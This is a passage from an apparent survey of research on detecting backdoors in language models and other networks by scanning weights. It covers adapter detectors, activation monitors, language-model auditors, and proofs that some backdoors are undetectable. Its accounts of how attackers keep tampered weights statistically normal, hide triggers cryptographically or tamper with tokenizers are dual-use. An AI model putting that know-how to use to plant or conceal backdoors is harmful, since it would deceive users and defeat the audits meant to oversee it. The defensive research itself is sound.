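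Overall, they found that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and that on large, complex models the traces become statistically insignificant. They call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach. It runs the model and works backwards to an input that activates the backdoor. This takes much more computing power, but it can produce the trigger as evidence, while a weight classifier gives only a score. One team proposed using weights to screen many models quickly and trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones.

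### Size and shape in poisoned adapters

LoRA adapters suit this approach well because all adapters for a base model share a starting point and a defender can feasibly train hundreds of them. The 20-number detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues depends on such a collection. Its clean calibration adapters were trained on eight datasets covering general instructions, reasoning, reading comprehension, code and sentiment. Half of the poisoned adapters were trained with the trigger "cf" and half with the phrase "Important update:", placed in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples.

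The detector converts each of the 20 numbers into a z-score and combines them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀z₂₀ + b))

The detector learns the weights w and the constant b from the labelled adapters. On a held-out part of the calibration set, every poisoned adapter scored above every clean one, and the threshold was set between the two groups. The final test used 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters for each of the three model families, and the detector classified all 300 correctly.

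The authors also tried each statistic alone. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the four attention matrices.

| Statistic | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| Top singular value's share | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Entropy of singular values | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Kurtosis of entries | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

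The Frobenius norm, the simplest measure of an outlier, did little better than guessing. The measures of shape did much better, and the poisoned adapters had the expected pattern of concentrated singular values and low entropy. But the best single statistic was different in each family, so a defender couldn't have known in advance which one to rely on.

Simple norm statistics do sometimes work well. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), they separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly. But an adapter's norm depends on its training time and learning rate as well as on what it learned, so a threshold that works for one training recipe may fail for another.

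Separability also depended on the depth of the layer that the adapter changed. On a combined measure that runs from 0 to 1, adapters that changed layer 21 scored 0.79 and those that changed layer 27 scored 0.74, compared with 0.27 for layer 3 and 0.07 for layer 9. The adapter's rank had much less effect. The main experiments used layer 21, which is close to the most favourable setting.

The perfect score is strong evidence that the detector can recognise a known attack in a new adapter, but much weaker evidence about unknown attacks, because the test used the same two triggers as the calibration set and its clean adapters came from four of the same eight datasets. The test also had only 50 clean adapters per family, so a detector with a false alarm rate of almost 6% would still produce no false alarms about one time in 20. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't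 know about the detector, and they describe robustness against an attacker who does know as an open problem.

### Reading what a change does

Singular values show how strong and how concentrated a change is, but not what it does. To find that out, a defender can look at the u vectors, the directions that the change writes into the output. The u vectors with the largest singular values have the most influence, so the main effects of fine-tuning often lie along the first few. Multiplying one of these by the output projection shows which tokens it favours.

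The adapter detector study tested this on Llama-3.2-3B. It looked for the attacker's chosen output, a form of "HACK", among the 20 tokens ranked highest by the top u vector of the attention output matrix in layer 21. If the output was absent, its rank was recorded as 21. The average rank was 21.0 for clean adapters and 20.35 when 1% of the training examples were poisoned, so weak backdoors were almost never readable. The average rank improved to 9.59 at 3% poisoning and 4.75 at 5%. This check can reveal only a backdoor's output, while a per-token statistic from Khilar can identify one of the trigger's tokens.

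Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the same vectors to monitor a model while it runs:

1. Subtract the base model's weights. In every layer, take the attention and feed-forward matrices that write to the running vector, and keep the top 20 u vectors of each change.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each u vector, record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the model's internal vectors. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1.)
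3. Flag any new input that falls outside a recorded range, and then widen the range to include it.

The monitor was tested on language models with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For four of the five backdoors trained with LoRA, it flagged every triggered conversation, and for the fifth it flagged 67%. For backdoors trained into all the weights, the average rates for the three types of trigger were 56%, 73% and 99%. It flagged at most 1.04% of ordinary conversations.

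The false alarm rate has a simple upper bound. If conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the nth one sets a new maximum for a given vector is 1/n, and the same goes for a new minimum. With t vectors, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 vectors to watch, so this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 conversations. The bound is a worst case because it adds the chances for all the vectors as if their alarms never coincided.

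The method needs the base model's weights and a supply of ordinary traffic, but not the fine-tuning data or any examples of the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan used two public collections of chatbot conversations as the traffic. If the traffic already contains the trigger, the recorded range grows to include it. This probably explains the 67% result, where the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Detection was much better with rarer words.

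They also tried the method without a base model, using singular vectors of the suspect model's own weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. This is discouraging for anyone who has only a merged model of unclear origin.

Unlike a scan, the monitor checks inputs, so it can warn of a backdoor only when someone uses it. To audit a model before release, a defender can read the conversations that produced the most extreme values, but these reveal a backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger. On OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data, many of the extreme conversations were requests for marketing plans or for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Both trace back to a collection of user conversations in the fine-tuning data. The vectors reflect what fine-tuning taught a model, and much of that is harmless.

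### Language models as readers of weights

Someone still has to decide whether a change is harmful, and researchers have begun using language models for this. The most direct approach is to give the model the raw weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned to read the weights of toy transformers. According to Bulut, the transformers had about 2,000 parameters, and in its best setting the language model detected 94% of the backdoored ones while flagging 20% of the clean ones. It did worse on a backdoor that used a different pathway through the network, with an AUC of 0.74. Reading full weight matrices this way becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

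Bulut therefore had a script condense the weight change into one page. The test models were fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M that write code for web requests. In the backdoored ones, a trigger phrase made the code contact a host ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". The page has two tables. The first lists tokens that lie along the main u vectors of the change in each layer. For the second, the script passes the vector of each of 115 tokens from example answers through the last feed-forward part of the old and the new model, then lists the tokens that the new model favours more than the old one does.

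On one backdoored page, the crucial row showed that the fine-tune favoured "invalid" at the token "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tunes did. That combination of favoured token and location revealed the backdoor. The row's score for how far it departed from the clean fine-tunes was 9.9, which would not have raised suspicion on its own because the top row of a clean fine-tune scored between 5.8 and 14.2.

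OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each page along with a brief of a few sentences on what the fine-tune was supposed to change. For comparison, Bulut wrote a simple rule that looks for a new word at a host name or web path, and gave GPT-6 Astra a page made by running both models on six example tasks without the trigger.

| Models | Evidence | Reader | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
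| Full fine-tunes | Weights | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Full fine-tunes | Weights | Simple rule | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 |
| Full fine-tunes | Outputs | GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| LoRA adapters | Weights | GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| LoRA adapters | Outputs | GPT-6 Astra | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The reader described the change correctly in all 40 of its correct flags. It was also using the relevant evidence, because it flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, but flagged 41 when he deleted the same number of other rows. When the brief said that the new host was intended, it flagged only one. A statistical score can't distinguish an approved change from a malicious one, because both can have the same weights.

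The simple rule found as many backdoors as the language model, though with more false alarms, so the main task is producing the page. In Bulut's main comparison, which also included reviews under other instructions, the language model's lead over the rule was not statistically significant. Running the scanned models on only six tasks gave better evidence than their weights did, even without the trigger, because the backdoor had also made the answer "invalid" more likely on ordinary inputs.

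Detection failed on the adapters because they changed only attention matrices. This left the table based on the last feed-forward part empty, and the other table listed a form of "invalid" for only seven of the 48. The page was also better suited to one type of backdoor than to others. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 redirects to a different new ending, but only six of 15 backdoors that added an extra web request and none of 12 that changed one character of the host name. It flagged two of 16 models with harmful changes proposed by another language model. In a small trial on the larger Gemma 3 1B, all nine backdoored models were flagged, and none of the 27 clean ones were.

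Tampering is much easier to detect with a clean model for comparison. In an earlier test that Bulut describes, a language model with tools for analysing weights was given pairs of fine-tunes, one clean and one backdoored, and picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only two of 17.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent read-only access to the weights of vision-language models, which take both images and text, and asked it to decide whether someone had edited the weights. The agent could not run the models and had no original versions to compare them with. It flagged every backdoored model and judged every clean one unedited.

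In its notes, the agent cites many of the signs that statistical scans look for. In the edited models, a few layers had unusual norms and low-rank disturbances while neighbouring layers were smooth. Some weights carried signals through otherwise inactive channels, and others pointed towards the output vector of a particular word, such as "Safe". In the clean models, norms changed smoothly from layer to layer and the singular values had no sudden breaks. When the agent found large weights in a clean model, it checked whether they fed a single output word before deciding they were a normal part of the architecture.

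These backdoors were direct edits to a small part of each network, and such edits are easier to spot than changes that ordinary training has spread across many layers. Dabholkar and colleagues also used only five base models. An auditor with a high false alarm rate could still make no mistakes on so few.

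## The case against relying on scans

Most of the results so far involve attackers who did little to hide their changes to the weights. A sceptic can therefore accept them all and still reject a clean scan as evidence that a model is untampered.

### Altered weights that look normal

A summary statistic discards most of the information in a matrix, including the position of each number. Swapping the first two entries of the row (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) leaves its mean, standard deviation, norm and histogram unchanged, but changes its output for the input (1, 0, 0) from 0.3 to −0.1. Someone who can alter thousands of weights can therefore change what a layer computes in many ways while keeping its overall statistics normal.

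*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) was an early demonstration that an attacker can put backdoors into image classifiers by editing the weights directly, without poisoning the training data. The edited models responded to the trigger at least 96% of the time and lost at most about three percentage points of accuracy. Hong and colleagues kept the edited weights within each layer's existing range to avoid creating outliers.

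They then checked whether a defender could see the edits in the distribution of the weights. They chose a small network that reads house numbers because the edits had changed a larger share of its weights than of any other model's. For each layer, they plotted the weights of a clean version, a version backdoored by poisoning, and a hand-edited version. The weights in all three followed a normal curve centred on zero.

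This evidence is thin because it consists of plots of one small network, with no test statistic. A second experiment provides better support. If the backdoors had depended on a few extreme weights, capping the size of those weights should have disabled them. Hong and colleagues lowered the cap until accuracy fell by 5%, and the backdoors still worked on at least 86% of triggered images.

Hong and colleagues concluded that a defender would struggle to spot the difference even with a clean model for comparison. That is true when comparing two distributions, but a reference scan would catch the swapped row above, where the difference is (−0.4, 0.4, 0). They accept that for any given backdoored network, some defence would detect it, but they doubt that any one defence can handle every backdoor.

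### The GradLock measurements

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. Its attack, GradLock, is a malicious training tool that hides some of the user's private training images in the model's weights, so that the attacker can extract them once the user publishes the model. GradLock adds no trigger and is not a backdoor, but it is a demanding test for a weight scan because it fills up to 60% of a layer with numbers unrelated to the model's task.

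The researchers trained 60 ResNet-18 image classifiers, ten clean and ten tampered for each of three datasets, and compared their weights with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value x, this test takes the share of weights at or below x in each sample, F₁(x) and F₂(x), and reports the largest gap:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table also gives each group's average standard deviation and its average distance from a normal curve, a statistic similar to D.

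| Dataset | Standard deviation, clean | Standard deviation, tampered | Distance from normal, clean | Distance from normal, tampered | D, clean against tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.221 | 0.237 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| Imagenette (objects) | 0.214 | 0.106 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.158 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.201 | 0.221 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.035 |

Testing whether the weights look normally distributed would be useless here, because on CelebA the tampered models' weights were closer to a normal distribution than the clean models' weights.

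Kim and colleagues describe the D values as relatively low and the changes as mostly within the usual variation between training runs. The Imagenette result doesn't fit that description, because the standard deviation fell by half. Two normal curves centred on zero with standard deviations of 0.214 and 0.106 have a D of about 0.16, so this change alone is enough to explain the reported 0.158. A seemingly modest D can therefore result from a change that the simplest scan would detect.

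On the other two datasets the standard deviation rose by 7% and 10%. Whether a defender could notice that depends on how much clean models differ from one another, and the comparison doesn't include D for pairs of clean models. Standard significance tables can't reliably make up for this, because they assume independent values and the weights of a trained network aren't independent. With a million weights in each sample, the tables would count any D above about 0.002 as significant at the 5% level. All three values are far above that, but D between two clean models might also exceed it. Kim and colleagues concede that a rigorous analysis of the weights might flag GradLock, but say that building such a detector would usually take many clean and tampered models.

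The test is also insensitive to edits that change only a small share of the weights. If an attacker changes a share p of the weights, no point on the cumulative curve can move by more than p, so D between the original and the edited model is at most p. Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 changed about 0.0002% of the stored numbers, so D could be at most roughly 0.000002, yet the reference scan flagged that edit easily.

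These experiments are strong evidence against scans that pool all the weights of a layer and look at the overall distribution. They provide much less evidence about reference scans, which neither team tested. However, an attacker who knows the statistic can evade a reference scan by training the model to keep that statistic normal, as experiments by Khilar show.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

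Experiments can only show that particular scans fail, but cryptographers have tried to prove that every possible scan fails.

The first such proofs are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The definition of "undetectable" works like a game. Someone flips a coin and hands the defender either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, and the defender guesses which it is:

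advantage = |2 × P(correct guess) − 1|

Guessing at random gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 1. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the network's size. The backdoor in these proofs is a secret key that lets its owner change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

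One of the theorems applies to every kind of classifier, but only when the defender can run the model and cannot look inside it. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input contains a valid digital signature, and changes the model's answer if it does. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature, so ordinary testing won't find an input that activates the backdoor. The construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. The theorem shows a limit of testing, and in that respect it favours scanning.

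The results that matter for scans cover a much narrower group of networks, those with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and where training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a defender with all the weights and the training data can't detect this tampering efficiently. For networks that use a cosine function, the proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, as does much of post-quantum cryptography. For networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, it assumes that a statistical problem called Sparse PCA is hard.

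Sparse PCA shows why looking at singular values can fail. The weights coming into each hidden unit form a vector w of d random numbers. In a clean network these vectors vary equally in all directions. In a backdoored one they vary slightly more along a secret direction v, which involves only k of the d coordinates:

clean: w ~ N(0, I)

backdoored: w ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

If θ is large, the extra variation produces an unusually large singular value. If θ is small enough, the variation is hidden by random fluctuations in the other directions, and the defender would have to know which coordinates to examine. With 512 coordinates and a direction that uses 22 of them, there are about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets. There are better methods than trying every set, but researchers know of none that is efficient when θ is this small, and they assume none exists.

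### How far the proofs extend

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove an undetectability result that holds even against a defender with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses n input values to a smaller number m. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

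The backdoor is a secret vector z. Adding z to any input changes the input a great deal but leaves the output almost unchanged, so the attacker could make two very different images look the same to a recognition system. If the first layer compresses n input dimensions to m, any test for the backdoor has an advantage of at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. When the layer compresses its input by a factor of 100, that limit is 0.1, and the best possible test would be right about 55% of the time.

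A defender with unlimited computing power could find z by trying every possibility, but this would not prove tampering, because honest networks of this type also contain such vectors. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one, since under standard assumptions about lattices nobody else can find one efficiently. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 gave its owner no real advantage. It was undetectable, but someone without the key could efficiently find input changes that worked even better.

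Neither result covers networks in which every weight has been trained, which include almost every model that people download. Proving the same for these networks is difficult because nobody has a formula for how a clean model's trained weights are distributed. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks and reports that weight-based defences failed in its experiments, but for this reason it lacks a full proof, which it names as a limitation.

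In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) define a clean model as a trained image classifier with random noise added to some of the weights in its final, fully connected layers. If the classifier separates its classes by a sufficient margin, the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so any sensible detector has to call it clean. The backdoored version has the same noise plus a weak signal along a secret sparse direction. The researchers prove that telling the two versions apart is at least as hard as Sparse PCA. The proof covers convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, two of the main designs for image models.

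The backdoors worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Three existing detectors, which run the model to search for a trigger, had an average advantage of 0.12 across all experiments.

This result is the closest to real practice, but a defender who holds the original checkpoint is better off than the theorem might suggest. Subtracting that checkpoint from the published model would show that someone had added noise to the final layers. The defender couldn't tell whether the noise contained a backdoor, but could refuse to use the model unless the publisher had a good reason for adding random noise after training. The attack also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. According to the proof, noise alone doesn't reduce accuracy, so a drop of that size is itself a clue. The theorem describes what happens as layers get wider and wider, which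 may explain why the experiments don't match it exactly.

For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives a proof that relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so thoroughly that someone reading its code learns almost nothing about how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the technique is still far too slow for practical use, and that even the models without a backdoor in this proof have to contain scrambled programs. A defender who found a scrambled program in an ordinary language model would have good reason to be suspicious.

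The proofs rule out a scan that works on every neural network. They do not cover ordinary language models fine-tuned from a public base, where it remains open whether a careful attacker can hide from every efficient scan. The proofs also require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers used in training. A dishonest supplier has that control, but someone who slips bad examples into an honest supplier's data does not.

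Several of these researchers would rather verify how a model was made than inspect the result. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training algorithm, using random numbers that the customer provides or can check. This would block attacks that tamper only with randomness. However, producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and the approach is much harder to apply when the supplier also decides how to train the model.

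### Kaneko's reply

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who works only through poisoned data can't get this kind of protection. Call the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger V, so that V(x) is 1 for triggered inputs and 0 for all others. The attacker labels a set of examples S according to V and trains a model on them. If the attack succeeds, the finished model misbehaves when V(x) is 1 and behaves normally otherwise. Whether it misbehaves is therefore a good prediction of V:

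h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise

The training procedure has thus learned the rule V from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule just as accurately. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker could use either of two secret rules to decide which lists were triggers. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models followed this rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' copies reached 85% to 93%. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers.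 The attackers' models fitted 82% to 87% of their training examples under this rule, but neither they nor the defenders' copies did better than chance on new lists.

The pattern was the same for three published attacks designed to be stealthy. On average, the attacker reached 86% accuracy and the defender 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words.

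The argument is sound, but it supports weight scans less than it seems to. The defender in the proof learns the rule from labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs, without examining the suspect model's weights. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no triggered examples. Kaneko says the result is about reconstructing the rule, which is a separate problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

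In one experiment, Kaneko got the examples by using PICCOLO, an existing trigger-inversion method, to propose inputs, then labelled them by checking whether the model misbehaved. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input. For one or two strings, this approach worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

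Khilar nevertheless sees the successful recovery of trigger words from fine-tuned weights as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim. This is reasonable as a view of which attackers a scan might catch. A backdoor introduced through poisoned data has to be simple enough for ordinary training to learn, so it may also leave a simple trace in the weights. Kaneko's theorem doesn't guarantee that such a trace will exist, or that any particular statistic will reveal it.

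### Tampering outside the scanned weights

Weight scans miss at least three kinds of tampering besides the altered chat templates that Düzgün found on Hugging Face.

The tokenizer file determines how text is split into tokens and which row of the embedding matrix each token uses. An attacker who changes this file can make the model receive different text from what the user typed, or show the user different text from what the model produced, without changing any weights.

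The software that runs a model can alter embedding vectors after looking them up. The weights on disk still match the original exactly, so they pass both a scan and a hash check.

Developers sometimes copy tokens from one model's vocabulary into another model, for example to combine two models that split text differently. An attacker can prepare a token that causes harm only after it is copied, so a defender has to check the model that receives the token as well as the one that supplied it.

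## Whether normal variation can be told from tampering

Most people who scan a model will have an ordinary fine-tune with a few odd values in its weights, not a cryptographic backdoor or an altered tokenizer. They will want to know whether training without tampering could have produced those values. The answer depends on the baseline, and supporters and critics of scanning disagree about baselines even before they consider what an attacker might do.

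### Embedding norms in clean models

Untampered embedding matrices contain many outliers, and many of these belong to tokens that rarely or never occur in training. Such tokens exist because developers usually build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searched more than 20 open models for these under-trained tokens. If a token never occurs in training, its embedding row keeps its small starting value or, with weight decay, shrinks towards zero. Many models therefore have two groups of embedding norms, a large group for ordinary tokens and a small group near zero.

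Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of each model's vocabulary and tested those tokens with prompts that get a model to write almost any normal token. The models typically failed to write 5% to 50% of them, which is 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary. Phi-2 failed on 103 of 999. So a model with 50,000 tokens could have 50 to 500 abnormal embedding rows without any tampering.

*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured every embedding row in four recent models. Each model has rows that no text uses, which are either padding to round up the matrix size or tokens the developers reserved for later.

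| Model | Median norm, unused rows | Median norm, ordinary rows |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 |

In all four models, 13 other rows have very low norms. These rows represent the 13 byte values that cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding. This is encouraging for scanning because a defender can check such an exact explanation.

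An ordinary token's norm depends on how often the token occurs, but the pattern varies between models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* cites earlier work in which frequent tokens had smaller norms than rare ones. Zhang and colleagues found mostly the opposite in Qwen3.8-27B. The median norm rises from 0.78 for tokens that occur about once in 180 million to 1.11 for those that occur about once in 5,600, then dips to 1.05 for the most frequent. Qwen3.5-9B has the same vocabulary, but its norms peak at a much lower frequency, about one occurrence in 180,000, and fall to 0.79 for tokens that occur about once in 560. (These frequencies are estimates from public text, since the training data is secret.) A norm of about 0.79 is therefore typical of very common tokens in Qwen3.5-9B and very rare ones in Qwen3.8-27B.

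The normal range of norms also depends on whether a matrix is used for input, output or both. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examined versions of OLMo-1B early in training. When the model had a separate embedding matrix, nearly all its norms still lay between 0.8 and 1.0. When the model used one matrix for both input and output, norms rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. But in GPT-2's output projection, many of the tokens with unusually large norms are rare, including some that cause strange behaviour, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).

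A single-model scan of row norms therefore can't use thresholds from another model, even a closely related one. It also can't skip the reserved tokens, because they are convenient triggers. One test model that Tanveer scanned had an edited embedding and produced a request to open the calculator when its input contained a reserved token. It makes sense to compare each reserved token with the others, but a token can also differ from the rest for innocent reasons. Land and Bartolo found 1,542 untrained special tokens in AI21's Jamba model and only one trained one, the marker for the start of a text.

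Honest developers also add tokens. Rakuten 7B, a model adapted for Japanese, has a larger vocabulary than its base model, and the embedding rows for its new tokens form a visible, separate cluster. A reference scan can't score those rows because the base model has no corresponding rows to subtract.

### Very large weights that clean models need

Individual weights can be outliers too. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) fitted a Weibull distribution to the sizes of the weights in 12 released models from seven families, using the middle 80% of each matrix. The median shape parameter for the feed-forward matrices was between 1.186 and 1.204 in every model, close to the value of about 1.20 for the normally distributed random numbers with which training starts. Outside the middle 80%, a few isolated weights had grown far larger than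 the rest.

Some of these weights, which Yu and colleagues discovered and named super weights, are essential. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the known super weights of several models to zero. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B and by a factor of 3,663 in the smaller OLMo-1B. A defender who tried to repair a suspicious model by removing its most extreme weights could therefore make it unusable.

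Extreme weights are also common where an attacker might make an edit. Eight of the ten largest weights that Subramanian and colleagues found were in feed-forward output matrices. Tanveer's tool-request backdoor was an edit to three matrices of this type.

A defender cannot tell which large weights matter from their size alone. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed weights chosen by size and found no measurable effect. However, super weights stay in the same place. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in the model's internal values on all 1,000 sample texts. A defender with the reference checkpoint can list the extreme weights in advance, and subtracting that checkpoint removes them from the scan unless fine-tuning has changed them.

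Different parts of a clean model also need different baselines. Ding found that the query and key matrices depart further from the starting shape than the feed-forward matrices do. The early feed-forward layers of a clean Qwen model also had a second population of unusually small weights, much of which came from channels that training had suppressed. Inactive channels are evidently normal on their own, but the language-model agent in *TrojanMaxxing* treated signals passing through otherwise inactive channels as a sign of editing.

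### Where to set the threshold

Suppose that the baseline is right and clean values really do follow a normal distribution. Even then, a threshold of 3 flags about 68 clean rows in a matrix of 50,000. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the matrix at 5%, the chance p for a single row has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^50,000 = 0.05

This gives a p of about one in a million and a threshold of about 4.75. The calculation assumes that the rows are independent, but a method that doesn't need this assumption gives almost the same threshold. For a million rows, the threshold rises only to about 5.3, so the number of rows is a minor problem that any defender can correct for. The assumption that scores are normally distributed is much more doubtful, since legitimate fine-tunes can produce scores far above 5.

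Small baselines have the opposite problem, because an outlier can hide itself. If the suspect value is part of its own baseline, it raises both the mean and the standard deviation. The highest possible z-score among n values occurs when all the others are equal:

largest z = (n − 1) / √n

For ten values this is 9 / √10, or 2.85, so a scan with a threshold of 3 could never flag anything, however extreme the outlier. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by n − 1. Dividing by n gives the √(n − 1) of the Phi-2 example, which is exactly 3 for ten values and still doesn't exceed the threshold.)

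The usual remedy is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normal:

robust z = (value − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Suppose ten rows shift by 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.40. The mean is 0.087 and the standard deviation is 0.110, so the last row has an ordinary z-score of 2.84, and a cutoff of 3 would miss it. The median is 0.05 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.01, which gives the same row a robust score of 23.6. The median and MAD would stay the same even if the last shift were 40.

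Robust scores do not separate tampered rows from rows that moved a long way through normal variation. Both score higher, because large movements no longer inflate the spread. Robust scores also fail when more than half the rows have not moved at all, as in the edited Phi-2, because the MAD is then zero.

Comparing a suspect model only with clean models also prevents an outlier from inflating the standard deviation used to score it. This removes the cap on its score, but a handful of models gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With five independent clean models and normally distributed values, a sixth clean model has about a 2.6% chance of scoring above 3 on a given token, roughly 19 times the figure in standard normal tables. Across 50,000 tokens, that is about 1,300 false alarms. A scan with a small clean baseline therefore needs a threshold taken from other clean models.

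### A separate baseline for each token

Khilar's method is the most careful attempt so far to measure normal variation in fine-tunes. Khilar first scored every token by how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes acted on it, then compared the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the score measured came from the base model.

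Khilar therefore standardises each token's score against clean fine-tunes:

1. Run the trusted base model on each token of the vocabulary, after five neutral openings such as "In the year". For each layer, record the average vector x that arrives there. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for 50,000 tokens, and the suspect model never runs.
2. Subtract the weights of one clean fine-tune from those of the suspect. Multiply the difference by each token's vector and take the norm of the result, averaged over the matrices that read the vector. This is the raw score, σ = average of ‖ΔW x‖.
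3. Do the same for every pair of models in a set of at least five other clean fine-tunes. Each token now has its own clean mean and standard deviation.
4. Convert the suspect's raw score for each token into a z-score, using that token's mean and standard deviation.
5. Take each token's highest z-score over the attention and feed-forward parts of the early layers, and report the top token that has at least three letters and no other characters.

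Suppose one token has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect model, and clean pairs give it a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Another has a raw score of 3.0, but its clean mean is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.2. The second token is the one to investigate because its z-score is 10, while the first token's is 0.5 despite its much higher raw score.

E-PUR divides by word frequency to correct for one known cause of variation. Khilar's method instead measures the variation in each token's score, whatever the cause. Because this estimate comes from few models, Khilar sets the minimum standard deviation at the 20th percentile over all tokens. Without this minimum, a token could get a huge z-score just because its few clean measurements happened to be close together.

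Khilar scanned three backdoors with both the standardised and the raw score, using the same weights. The standardised score found a trigger token every time and the raw score never did, so Khilar concludes that the method recovers nothing without standardising. In an earlier version, however, raw scores found the trigger in 11 of 12 backdoored SmolLM2-360M models and all three Qwen2.5-0.5B models. They missed it in all three GPT-2-medium and all three Pythia-410m models, while standardised scores found it in all six of those models. Standardising seems to make the method work across different models, although the raw score is sometimes enough.

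The results also depend on how tokens are represented. In another comparison of 12 backdoored models, the method found the correct word in eight when it used each token's plain embedding at every layer, and in all 12 when it used the vectors from the first step. In the four models it missed, the early layers had been frozen during the poisoned training.

Khilar then applied the procedure to new triggers without changing it further. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, the top token was part of the trigger. Random guesses from about 50,000 tokens would almost never get even one of the 14 right. Fine-tuning had left the embedding matrix unchanged, so a scan of its rows would have found nothing.

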